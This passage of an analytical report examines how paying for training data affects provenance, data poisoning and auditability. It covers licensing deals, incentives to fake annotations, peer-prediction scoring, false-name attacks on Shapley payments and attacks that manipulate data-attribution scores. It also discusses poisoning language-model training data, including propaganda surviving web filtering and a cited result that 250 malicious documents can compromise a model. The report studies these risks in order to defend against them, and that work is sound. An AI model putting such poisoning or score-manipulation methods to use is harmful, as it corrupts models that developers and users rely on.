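# How paying for training data changes data provenance, poisoning risk and auditability

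## What developers pay for, and what payment could change

Training data are the texts, images, recordings and human judgements that an AI model learns from. Developers of the first large language models took most of this material from the open web and paid nobody for it. They still copy the web, but they now also license archives from newspapers, book publishers and internet forums, and hire people, from casual workers to lawyers and bankers, to write and grade material for their models.

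Much of the debate about paying for training data concerns fairness to the people who made the data, but payment may also change how far anyone can trust them. A model learns its behaviour from its training data, so someone who can add items to the data can deliberately change that behaviour. Researchers call this data poisoning. Payment could affect how well a developer knows where its data came from, how hard the data are to fake or corrupt, and whether anyone outside the company can check. A payment scheme can improve one of these and worsen another.

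### How data enter a model

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a text into a prediction of the next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of predicting the word after "she turned". The model's guesses are close to random early in training. The training program adjusts the weights a little after each sentence, and the guesses improve over a vast number of sentences. This first and longest stage of training is called pretraining.

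Frontier developers publish little about what goes into their pretraining data. The clearest view comes from Olmo 3, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released all the training data. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 76.1% of the mix. Academic PDFs collected by the team's own crawler made up 13.6%, and most of the rest was program code.

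Developers use far less data in the later stages and choose it more carefully. In fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, often by human raters. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in this trade for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describe several such tasks. In one kind, the model gets a software project with a bug, and the grader runs the project's tests. In another, the model uses an imitation Bloomberg financial terminal to find the growth rates of some companies, and the grader compares its figures with the correct ones.

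Pretraining uses mostly scraped text, plus licensed archives, while hired human work goes mainly into the later stages. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, observe that volume drives the value of pretraining data and that buyers pay premium prices for the curated datasets used afterwards. Paid data therefore probably make up a small share of all tokens, but that share is a poor measure of their importance. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer material out of pretraining partly because it has an outsized effect on a model's test results.

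A current frontier model draws on all of these sources. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, pages from the company's own crawler, content from partners, private datasets from third parties, users' conversations, text that earlier models generated, and work by "experienced professionals". It does not name the partners or give the amount of data from each source. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* reproduces Anthropic's list for its Claude 4 models, which is nearly the same: the public web, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and data that Anthropic generated.

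### Ways of paying

The simplest arrangement is a price per item. The publisher HarperCollins asked thousands of its authors for permission to license their nonfiction books to an AI company at $5,000 a title. According to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*, an author who agrees receives half the fee, the AI system may reproduce no more than 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book, and the buyer pledges not to scrape piracy sites. The Guild, an association of writers, called the buyer "an unknown AI company," but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list it as Microsoft.

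Larger sellers charge a flat fee for a whole archive or a continuing feed. In May 2024 OpenAI bought access to new and old articles from News Corp. According to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *OpenAI to start using news content from News Corp*, the companies would not discuss the deal's length or value, but *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported that it was worth more than $250 million over five years. Two years later Quartz still ranked it as the largest licensing agreement with a disclosed value. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that part of the payment consists of credits for OpenAI's services.

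Paid annotation is piece-rate or hourly work that produces labels, ratings, prompts, answers or grading rules. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits such workers for AI developers, puts their average pay at about $31 an hour in early 2026, within a range from $12 to more than $200 (*AI Trainer Salary*).

At the top of that range, annotation overlaps with commissioned expert work, where a developer orders new material to its own specification. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills,'*, reports that Mercor advertises an average of $86 an hour for its experts and payments of about $2 million a day, and that it says it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. The experts typically judge a model's financial memo or legal brief against a detailed list of criteria. Both hourly averages come from a firm that uses them to attract applicants, so they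 may overstate actual pay. Developers also buy finished tasks for reinforcement learning, which Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly priced at $200 to $2,000 each.

In the last arrangement, the people who make the data get nothing, or are paid in kind. A platform offers a free service, and its terms of service give it rights over whatever users write there, which it can then sell. Google pays Reddit, the discussion forum, about $60 million a year for its users' posts. When Reddit listed on the stock market in 2024, its data contracts were worth a total of $203 million over two to three years, according to Quartz. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) note in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* that the volunteers who wrote the posts received none of this money.

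Reddit is an aggregator, meaning a platform, publisher or vendor that gathers many people's data and sells access to it. The person who writes, records or labels the data is the contributor. Payment records trace the money only to those who receive it, and in most large deals it stops at the aggregator. Two other schemes aim to get money past the aggregator. A collective licence is one agreement, negotiated by a body for many rightsholders, that lets a developer use all their works. A data dividend would pay many people for the use of data without tying the payment to any particular item.

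### Provenance, integrity and auditability

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who made it, on what terms it was transferred and how it was altered. Data have integrity if they are what their supplier says they are and nobody has faked or tampered with them. Auditability is how far someone other than the developer can check what data a model learned from.

Suppose a developer licenses the archive of a trade magazine. The contract names the owner, so the developer can say exactly whom it paid and for what. But the magazine's editors may have filled the last two years with chatbot-written articles under invented bylines. The archive then has a clear owner but poor integrity, and its provenance is less complete than it looks, because the record identifies the magazine but not who or what wrote the articles. If the contract is also confidential and the archive is behind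 a paywall, outsiders can't find any of this out.

Olmo 3 is close to the reverse case. Anyone can download and search its training data, so the data is about as easy to audit as training data can be. But most of the documents are web pages, and nobody knows who wrote a large share of those pages or why.

Computer security has long treated origin and correctness as separate problems. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, discuss programs that fetch data from the web with cryptographic guarantees. Such a system can prove that a weather report came from a particular site. It cannot prove that it is raining in New York. Allen and colleagues do allow that a trustworthy source is often a strong proxy for trustworthy data, and the case for buying data leans heavily on that proxy. (They also use "data integrity" more narrowly than the definition above, for the guarantee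 that a program fetched the data correctly from their source.)

### Two opposed expectations

When a developer scrapes a page, nobody has vouched for it, and if it turns out to be fake, the developer has nobody to sue and no supplier to drop. When a developer buys data, there is a named seller with future sales to lose and a contract that describes the data. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) makes the optimistic case that licensing gives developers lawful access to reliable, higher-quality data. It counts roughly 280 licensing deals by April 2026, which suggests that many buyers see some advantage in licensing, though the wish to avoid lawsuits would be enough to explain many of those deals.

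Payment can also force people to keep records. Jia and colleagues point out that paying contributors according to what they contributed requires a log of who supplied which data and how the developer used them. Buyers also have a financial stake in quality. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds reinforcement-learning tasks, that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. That is more than most tasks cost to buy, so a faulty task wastes the money spent on computing as well as its price.

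On the pessimistic view, payment also gives people a reason to fake data. A contractor on piece rates who submits a hundred chatbot answers earns a hundred fees, while a volunteer who pastes them into a forum earns nothing. One researcher at a young AI company asked Barber and Denain how a developer can make sure that its contractors are "not just using LLMs", and called motivating them and checking their work "the grunt work" of the business. A seller's reputation helps only if the buyer can tell good data from bad, which is difficult when the fakes are competent.

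Both parties to a sale also have reasons to keep the details secret. Data is easy to copy, so a seller who lets a buyer examine it fully may have given it away. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox. Buyers, for their part, have rivals. Two founders of companies that build training tasks independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, and a developer that pays such a premium is unlikely to publish what it bought. Some developers build tasks in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential. By contrast, anyone with a browser can usually read a scraped web page. Paying for data can therefore leave a developer with better records of its own data while outsiders can inspect less of that data.

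These two views are compatible, and which one holds depends largely on the form of payment. Jia and colleagues argue that a one-off buy-out ends the originator's financial stake in data quality, maintaining consent records and policing misuse. If they are right, the hopeful view holds best for sellers who expect to be paid again, and much of the expected benefit of payment is lost when sellers receive a lump sum, as Jia and colleagues find they often do in this market.

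### The web as the standard of comparison

For pretraining text, the realistic alternative to paid data is the scraped web, which people manipulate for money and for politics without any AI developer paying them. Judging paid data against a clean corpus, which developers do not have, will always make it look bad.

Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Their first filters discarded 84.6% of them: blocklisted spam and adult sites, texts that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, common spam phrases, and anything not in English. The team then removed duplicates and scored the remaining pages for quality. These steps catch crude junk, but they don't establish who wrote a page, who paid for it or whether it is true, so a fluent article from a propaganda site can pass.

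Some state-linked propaganda evidently reaches training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's disinformation research group, reports an audit of Common Crawl that found material from the Pravda network, a set of websites with links to the Kremlin; Glassbridge, an operation close to the Chinese government; and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Developers discard much of the crawl, so finding material there is weak evidence that models were trained on it. But in some cases a prompt could make a major open-weights model (one whose weights anyone can download) reproduce the material almost word for word, which suggests that it had survived the filtering. This doesn't show how much the material changes the answers that ordinary users get. The amount need not be large to have an effect, since DFRLab cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough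 to compromise a model.

Developers mostly add paid data to web data rather than replacing it, as the GPT-6 Astra summary illustrates, so licensing a clean archive doesn't remove a poisoned page elsewhere in the same corpus. Commissioned tasks and expert ratings have no close equivalent on the web. Instead of paying people for them, developers can usually use another model's output or conversations from users who agreed to terms of service. If a contractor secretly uses a chatbot, the developer gets model output anyway and pays more for it.

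No single kind of evidence is enough to establish how payment compares with these alternatives. Economic theory can show what a payment rule rewards, provided its assumptions about people's motives and the buyer's knowledge hold. Controlled experiments test whether an attack, a defence or a change in pay has an effect under conditions the researchers chose. Contracts record what the parties promised. Audits and official disclosures show what a dataset contains or what a developer admits to using, but they cover only the parts that someone has made available. Reports of fraud show that a scheme has worked at least once, but not how often, because successful fraud tends to stay hidden. Trials of provenance tools measure whether a record of origin survives copying, editing and deliberate removal.

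## What economic theory predicts when data are bought

A buyer can't judge data without getting the chance to copy them, a problem called the verification paradox, so a developer often has to buy on trust. Economic theory can show who profits from abusing that trust under a given payment rule.

### How bad data can drive out good

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof argued that good and bad second-hand cars sell for the same price because sellers know which cars are "lemons" and buyers don't. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this argument to datasets, whose accuracy buyers cannot verify from the file alone.

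Suppose a good set of annotated legal contracts is worth $100,000 to a developer and costs its seller $70,000 to produce. A poor imitation is worth $20,000 and costs $5,000. The developer can't tell them apart, so it will pay at most the average value. If 70% of the datasets are good, the average is $76,000 and sellers of good data cover their costs. If more imitators arrive and the good share drops to 60%, the average is $68,000 and sellers of good data lose money on every sale. They leave, the developer realises that only imitations remain, and the price falls to $20,000 or less. Nobody sells good data any more, although each good dataset was worth $30,000 more to the developer than it cost to make.

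Data don't fit Akerlof's lemons model perfectly. His sellers know the quality of what they sell, whereas *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) points out that data sellers frequently don't know how useful a dataset will be to a given buyer. That objection applies less to authenticity, since a contractor who pasted in a chatbot's answers knows it. The lemons argument is therefore strongest for faults like this, which damage the data's integrity. Even a full inspection can leave provenance in doubt because, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note, it does not reveal whether the seller had the right to sell the data.

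Documenting the data helps an honest seller stand out only if the documentation would cost a dishonest seller more. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a buyer learns nothing from a datasheet (a standard description of how someone collected a dataset) if any seller can write an equally good one, but learns a great deal if auditors check it and false claims are expensive. A provenance record that nobody checks is as uninformative as an unaudited datasheet.

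Sellers can also offer free samples. Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan (2026), in *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples*, model a buyer who wants to estimate some quantity and sellers whose measurements are either precise or noisy. With enough competing sellers, each gives away as many samples as the rules allow, since any seller who holds back loses the sale. But under some conditions no seller offers any. A sample might expose poor data, and even a good sample can reduce revenue, because a buyer who knows that the data are precise needs fewer of them. The model leaves out two of the main concerns in a real sale: that sellers might pick out their best items as samples, and that buyers might use the samples for more than evaluation.

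The buyer can also check the data after delivery. In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026), sellers state their price and the quality of their data, and the buyer runs a statistical test on the winning seller's data. The test is noisy, so sellers can still exaggerate a little, but it discourages large exaggerations. It measures how informative the data are, so competently fabricated data might pass.

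### When faking pays

A buyer offers a worker *p* for a single task, such as writing a hard chemistry question with a worked solution. Honest work takes time and effort worth *h* to the worker, and faking takes time and effort worth *f*. The buyer catches a fake with probability *q*. A worker who is caught gets no pay and also suffers a penalty worth *L*, for instance because the buyer closes the account and the worker loses future jobs.

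An honest worker earns *p* − *h*. A faker can expect to earn (1 − *q*)*p* − *qL* − *f*. Comparing the two, faking is more profitable when

*h* − *f* > *q*(*p* + *L*).

The left side is the effort that faking saves, and the right side is the pay and penalty at stake, multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose the pay is $15, honest work costs the worker $10, faking costs 50 cents and the penalty is $50. Faking then saves $9.50. If the buyer catches one fake in ten, the expected loss is $6.50, so the worker does better by faking. If the buyer catches one in five, the expected loss rises to $13 and the worker does better by being honest.

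Higher pay gives this worker more reason to stay honest, because they have more to lose. But it also attracts more people who can't write the chemistry question at all. Such a person can only fake the work or stay away, and staying away earns nothing, so they fake it whenever (1 − *q*)*p* − *qL* − *f* > 0. With the same numbers, their expected profit is $8 a task if the buyer catches one fake in ten and still $1.50 if it catches one in five. The checks that keep the able worker honest therefore don't keep this person out.

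The table gives the share of fakes that the buyer has to catch in each case.

| Pay | Penalty | To keep an able worker honest | To keep out someone who can only fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $50 | 15% | 22% |
| $25 | $50 | 13% | 33% |
| $15 | none | 63% | 97% |
| $25 | none | 38% | 98% |

The penalty for being caught matters more than the pay. Most of that penalty is the loss of an account with a good record, which is a small loss to someone who can buy or rent another one cheaply. *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (2026) argues more generally that cheap pseudonyms undermine any system that relies on records of who cheated. As the penalty *L* approaches zero, the buyer has to catch nearly every fake to keep out people who can't do the work.

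A buyer might try to make up for rare checks with harsh penalties. In a related model, *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) finds that the chance of detection and the size of the penalty affect behaviour only through their product, though mixes with the same product are not equally good for welfare. One reason to avoid harsh penalties is that checks also flag honest people. If the buyer wrongly rejects honest work with probability *r*, and imposes the same penalty, the condition for faking becomes *h* − *f* > (*q* − *r*)(*p* + *L*). If *q* is 20% and *r* is 8%, the honest worker expects to lose 20 cents a task and quits, while the person who can only fake still makes $1.50, so the quality check itself recreates Akerlof's problem.

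This model assumes that people care only about money. Many workers wouldn't fake data even if it paid, so the inequality can be used to tell when a payment rule rewards faking, but not to predict how many people will do it.

### Ratings with no answer key

A detection rate of one in five is only possible if the buyer can recognise a fake. Honest workers disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better, and there is no correct answer to compare their ratings with.

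In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how a company could pay such raters. They find that checking ratings against an expert's works poorly, because a careful rater may have different preferences. They propose checking instead whether each rater's own ratings are consistent. They also compare two contracts with an ideal one in which the company can see quality directly. If pay rises in proportion to measured quality, checking four times as many ratings cuts the shortfall from the ideal to a quarter of its size. If pay has just two levels, with and without a bonus, the same increase cuts the shortfall only to a little under half. However, their model treats a careless rating as a coin flip. A worker who sends every question to one chatbot will look fairly consistent, so the check could mistake that worker for a careful one.

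Peer prediction compares raters with each other instead. The mechanism in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) pays each rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's. Honest reporting is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. But the buyer needs to know in advance how honest raters' answers correlate, as *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) explains. Simply paying raters to agree would avoid that requirement, but they could then all give the same answer to every question and collect full pay.

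*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) solves this for yes-or-no questions by giving each rater several of them. A rater earns a bonus for agreeing with a peer on the same question and pays a penalty if their answer to one question matches the peer's answer to a different question. Suppose raters judge whether messages are harmful, half of the messages are, and a careful rater is right 80% of the time. Two careful raters agree on the same message 68% of the time (both right, 64%, or both wrong, 4%) and match on unrelated messages 50% of the time, so their average score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. If they both answer "harmless" to everything, the bonus and penalty cancel and the score is zero. Coin flips also average zero. Under this rule, everyone earns the most in the equilibrium where all raters make full effort and answer honestly. *Informed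 Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends the approach to questions with more than two answers, with a slightly weaker guarantee.

Chatbots undermine this guarantee. Two raters who copy the same chatbot agree on every message but match on unrelated messages only half the time, so they score 0.50 and earn far more than careful raters. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the buyer put the questions to a chatbot too. The scoring rule then compares raters' answers only across questions to which the buyer's chatbot gave the same answer. Within such a group, people who copied that chatbot all give one answer, so the bonus and the penalty cancel out and they score zero. Careful raters still score about 0.12 in the example if the chatbot is also right 80% of the time, because their answers contain information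 about individual messages that the chatbot's answers don't.

The repair works only if the buyer's chatbot resembles the ones that workers use and people know things that chatbots don't. Zhang and colleagues tested these assumptions on two sets of subjective labels and five kinds of language model. When the buyer and the cheats used the same model, human answers consistently correlated more strongly with each other than the leftover chatbot answers did. That is enough to catch people who copy or guess on some of their questions. The stricter assumption needed to rule out every form of cheating did not hold. Someone who forms an honest opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's answer may escape detection, though few people trying to save effort would go to that trouble.

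Preference ratings are harder still, because comparing one pair of replies is a different task from comparing another. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, rely on the tendency of preferences to be transitive. If a rater prefers reply A to reply B, others will probably prefer some third reply C to B, and A to C. Under their rule, one peer compares C with B, another compares C with A, and the rater is rewarded when the peers' choices fit the rater's own. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more. The proof assumes that raters maximise their average pay, share the same beliefs about the replies in general, and have preferences that are transitive in a strong statistical sense. Data on people's tastes in sushi and music didn't satisfy these assumptions perfectly, but the rule still favoured honest reports.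 A chatbot's preferences are probably quite transitive too, so this rule seems to share the weakness that Zhang and colleagues try to repair.

A truthful equilibrium helps only if people reach it. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) had people play a repeated game with peer-prediction payments, and the players coordinated on uninformative answers. Most players who did not face these payments were consistently truthful. The researchers suggest that such schemes may do harm when answering honestly takes about as much effort as answering strategically. They ran the experiment before multi-task rules were well developed, so it doesn't show that every later design fails, but it is a reason not to assume that a clever payment rule does better than no rule.

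### Raters who want to steer the model

In the models so far, every contributor wants money or an easier job. Someone who poisons data wants to change what the trained model does, and wages have little influence on that person. In the faking example, suppose that a corrupted task is worth an extra $100 to the contributor if it goes undetected. With one fake in five caught, a penalty of about $33 a task would keep an ordinary worker honest, but deterring this contributor would take about $433.

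Raters who care how the model turns out have a reason to distort their answers, even if they don't want to sabotage it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to pull the model towards what they like. In an example with two raters, one cares only about conciseness and the other only about warmth. The developer can choose between style A, which scores 1/2 on both qualities, and style B, which scores 3/4 on conciseness and 0 on warmth. With honest reports, A gives the two raters a combined 1 and B gives 3/4, so the developer picks A. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like conciseness, A's reported total falls to 1/2 while B's stays at 3/4. The developer then picks B, and the first rater gets 3/4 instead of 1/2.

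In the worst case, a single rater of this kind can make the outcome of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad for the group. A rule is strategyproof if honesty is every rater's best choice, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* raters, any strategyproof rule can end up delivering only 1/*k* of the best achievable total satisfaction. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that, with three or more possible winners, the only voting rule nobody can manipulate is one in which a fixed voter decides. Suppose there are ten raters, and the deciding one likes option A slightly more than option B, while the other nine love B and get nothing from A. The rule selects A, which is worth 1 in total, over B, which is worth nearly 10.

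They get around the theorem by narrowing the problem. Their method estimates how much weight each rater puts on each quality and uses the median weight in place of the average, with an allowance for estimation error. A rater who already wants more warmth than the median rater can't move the median by exaggerating. Honesty is then nearly optimal, and the model approaches the best one for the group as the numbers of raters and ratings grow. These results require that a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known qualities, that the ratings cover a wide enough range of possible behaviour, and that the developer can adjust each quality without affecting the others. The last assumption is strong, and it fails in the two-style example, where the only way to get more conciseness is to give up warmth.

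That model does not include payment. Hiring raters with no stake in the outcome would remove the motive to steer it, but those raters would also have less reason to take care, so the developer would again face the problem of workers who prefer to guess.

### Payment by contribution, and false names

Contribution-based payment divides money among data owners according to how much their data improved the model. This seems to address fake data directly, since owners earn nothing for useless data. Such schemes usually start from the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory.

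Credit is hard to assign because the value of a dataset depends on what data the developer already has. The Shapley value accounts for this by averaging over the orders in which the data could be added. In each order, owners add their data one at a time, and each is credited with the resulting improvement in the model. An owner's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders. The Shapley values add up to the whole improvement, two owners whose data are interchangeable get the same amount, and an owner whose data never affect the model's performance gets nothing.

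Suppose a developer wants X-rays with diagnoses. A clinic has the images and an index linking each image to a patient number. A laboratory has the diagnoses, listed by patient number. Neither dataset is useful alone, and together they are worth 1. An owner's Shapley value is the value their dataset adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. Whichever dataset joins second adds the full value of 1, and each is second in one of the two orders, so each owner's Shapley value is 1/2.

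Now the clinic registers the images under one name and the index under another. The data are useful only when all three parts are present, so the name that joins last is credited with their full value. Each name comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each is valued at 1/3. The clinic now collects 2/3 instead of 1/2 without adding any data, and the laboratory's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. This is a false-name attack, in which one person poses as several contributors to collect more money.

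The calculation follows an example by Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, who also give the general formula. If *n* owners are all indispensable, each starts with 1/*n*. When one of them splits into *k* indispensable names, there are *n* + *k* − 1 names with equal shares, and the splitter holds *k* of them. The splitter's income therefore rises by a factor of

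*nk* / (*n* + *k* − 1).

With two owners, splitting into two names multiplies one owner's income by 4/3. With ten owners and five names, the factor is about 3.6, and it approaches *k*, the number of names, as the number of owners grows.

It follows that no payment rule can both pay every registered name exactly its Shapley value and guarantee that nobody ever gains by splitting. Any rule that pays Shapley values raises the clinic's payment from 1/2 to 2/3 when the clinic splits.

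The theorem does not rule out losses from splitting. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) describes a case where a player loses most of their share by splitting into many small parts, because any one part is enough to complete a winning group and the parts compete with each other. Splitting increases the player's share when the parts are useless without each other, as the images and the index are.

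The theorem also does not cover every payment rule. The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value, averages an owner's contribution over all possible groups of other owners instead of all orders. It gives the clinic a total of 1/2 both before and after the split, so the clinic gains nothing. But the laboratory's value falls to 1/4, which leaves a quarter of the money undistributed. If the developer scales up the payments to distribute the rest, the clinic gets 2/3, as it does under the Shapley value.

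Burnat and Davidson propose paying for groups of similar items instead of paying by name. The system first groups items that appear to be copies or near-copies, based on evidence such as matching file fingerprints, close similarity in meaning or a shared source. It then keeps one representative from each group and calculates a Shapley value for the group, so submitting ten paraphrases of an article adds nothing to the total. The system also has to divide each group's money in a way that doesn't reward opening extra accounts. If it pays every account in a group equally, someone who shares a group with one stranger can raise their share from 1/2 to 2/3 by opening a second account.

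In a test of the idea on artificial data, one of eight providers copied items and spread them over several accounts. Under ordinary Shapley payments, this provider earned 1.74 times what it would have earned honestly. Grouping reduced the ratio to 0.96.

Grouping did not reduce the earnings of an attacker who divided a dataset into three parts with no items in common, who earned 1.60 times the honest amount without grouping and 1.61 times with it. The clinic's images don't look like its index, so comparing items will not connect the two accounts. Loosening the definition of similarity made things worse, because the system began to merge the data of unrelated providers. To stop a split like this, the buyer has to know who is behind each account, through identity checks, linked payment details or licence records.

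Resale raises a similar problem because the first buyer of a dataset can copy it and sell it on, which gives the original owner less reason to sell. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Data Trading via Profit Reallocation*, propose passing part of the proceeds from each later sale back to earlier sellers in the chain. In their simulations, this more than doubled the number of trades. They leave false identities to future work, but a trader who invented an extra seller in the chain might collect an extra share.

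Even imperfect identity checks can limit how many names a contributor uses, because each additional name is worth less than the one before. If the X-ray data are worth $12,000, the clinic gains $2,000 from its second name, $1,000 from a third and $600 from a fourth. Any fixed cost per name therefore limits the number of names, and a cost above $2,000 would prevent the split. A costly identity also makes a closed account harder to replace, which restores the penalty that deters fakers. However, contributors lose some privacy because they have to tell the buyer more about who they are.

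## Experiments on cheating contribution-based payment

Contributors who split a dataset among false names can collect more money without changing any of the data. Contribution-based payment also gives sellers a reason to alter their data to score higher, and developers a reason to alter the model to owe less. Researchers have tested both kinds of cheating, so far only on small models and with simulated money.

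### From scores to payments

A data attribution method gives each training item a score for its influence on a particular output. The ideal score would come from retraining the model without the item and measuring how much less likely the output became. Doing that for millions of items would take too much computation, so practical methods estimate the score from the finished model.

Many of them use gradients. The gradient for a text is a list with one number for each weight in the model, showing how much a small change in that weight would change the model's error on the text. During training, an item's gradient determines which way the item pushes the weights. An attribution program computes one gradient for the training item and another for the output, then compares them. If training on the item pushes the weights in a direction that also makes the output more likely, the item gets a high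 score. The standard formula, called an influence function, is

*score* = *g*(output)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(item),

where *g* stands for a gradient. *H*, the Hessian, describes how the training error curves as the weights change, and the formula uses it to allow for how far the weights would actually move in response to each push. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, and Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, made such scores cheaper to compute by compressing the gradients. The method that Choe and colleagues developed, LoGra, can score a billion tokens of text against the outputs of a model with eight billion weights.

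These scores depend on the size of the gradients as well as their direction. Ignoring *H*, suppose a model has only two weights and the output's gradient is (1, 1). A passage with the gradient (0.3, 0.3) points in the same direction and scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A passage with the gradient (3, −1) points about 63 degrees away but scores 3 − 1 = 2. Passages that the model predicts badly tend to have large gradients, so an odd passage can outrank a relevant one. Choe and colleagues found that such outliers often rank highest on plain influence scores, and corrected for this by rescaling the scores.

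Under a top-*k* rule, the payer ranks all the training items by score for each output and pays only the *k* highest, because low scores are mostly noise. *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compares dividing the money among these items equally, in proportion to their scores, and by rank. If a generated song earns a dollar and the payer splits it equally among the top 1,000 items, each gets a tenth of a cent and the item in place 1,001 gets nothing.

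Deng and colleagues simulated these payments for 500 generated pieces of pop music and 28,000 training pieces. When only the top training piece was paid for each output, 1% of the training pieces received 60% of the money. When the payment for each output was split into 500 equal shares, the best-paid 1% received 2.6%. The researchers also retrained models without random groups of training pieces and compared the effect of removing each group with the effect predicted from the scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was between 0.30 and 0.41, so the scores only roughly measure who contributed what, even when nobody cheats.

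### Sellers who raise their scores

The first systematic study of cheating by sellers was *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024). It considers a seller who supplies data for a regularly updated model. The seller can't see the other sellers' data, the model's weights or the scores, but can use the previous version of the model to predict which data are likely to score well in the next. In most of the image tests, the developer had 10,000 training images and bought 1,000 more, 100 of them from the cheating seller. Those 100 were real, correctly labelled images that the seller had altered too slightly for a person to notice. For each test image, the developer divided the payment equally among the 100 highest-scoring training images.

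In one version of the attack, the seller trains imitation models on similar data and uses them to find changes that raise the score. This multiplied the seller's share of the money by 2.1 to 4.6. In the other version, the seller only needs to query the developer's existing model. The seller changes the images to make them harder for the model, which exploits the bias towards outliers and multiplied the seller's share by 1.9 to 6.4. In the most extreme case, about 1% of the data accounted for 6.3% of the money. The same approach worked on a small language model trained on Shakespeare, where a seller who supplied 20 of 6,274 passages multiplied their share by 2.6.

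Random changes of the same size made almost no difference in two of the three image tests where Wang and colleagues tried them. In the other test, they raised the seller's share by about a third, while the weaker of the two attacks raised it by 85%, so a small part of the gain there may come from altering the images in any way. In every test, the buyer would know exactly who had sold the altered images, but the data would lack integrity because the images are no longer what the seller says they are.

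An organisation can also cheat without handing over any data. Hospitals that are not allowed to share patient records can still train a model together if each trains a copy on its own records and sends only the resulting weight updates to a coordinator, who combines them. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement with ten participants on standard image datasets in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*. Their main scoring method is a version of the Shapley value, applied to each participant's updates as a whole instead of to the gradients of individual items.

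The cheat in this study is the participant that scores lowest when everyone is honest. It adds a small number of synthetic images to its data, mostly of kinds that it lacks, and designs them so that its updates look useful and normal. Across nine combinations of dataset and model, this moved the cheat from tenth place to between second and seventh. The same method did little for participants who already ranked near the top.

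A coordinator would normally look for cheating by testing the shared model. Crude sabotage, such as mislabelling images, lowered the model's accuracy by 7 to 13 percentage points. The score-raising attack changed accuracy by between −4.4 and +7.1 points, and by less than three points in most cases. A coordinator has no honest run for comparison, so a difference of that size would be hard to notice. Gao and colleagues also tried a standard filter that removes unusual updates. It caught the cheat in at most 2% of rounds, while picking one participant at random would have caught it in 10%.

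The tests miss the attack because they check for harm to the model, which the attack isn't meant to cause. Some of the extra credit may be deserved, since generated images that fill a gap in the data can help the model. But a hospital that earned money this way would be passing off generated images as patient records, and a payment rule based only on usefulness would pay it for doing so.

### Buyers who lower the authors' scores

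The developer controls the model used to compute the scores. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, showed that a dishonest trainer can use this control to favour chosen items. They trained small image classifiers that behaved almost like the honest ones but gave a chosen training image the highest influence score. This succeeded for 64% to 88% of the images they tried, with a loss of at most three points of accuracy. They also proved that in some cases no model of this type can give a particular item the highest score. Their trainer knows the scoring method and optimises against it, so one defence they suggest is a cryptographic proof that the developer trained the model honestly.

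That defence would not be enough against the method in *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026), in which the developer follows the rules and never sees a score. An independent third party holds authentic copies of the data, chooses the scoring method and examines the model the developer actually uses. The developer decides only how to train the model further.

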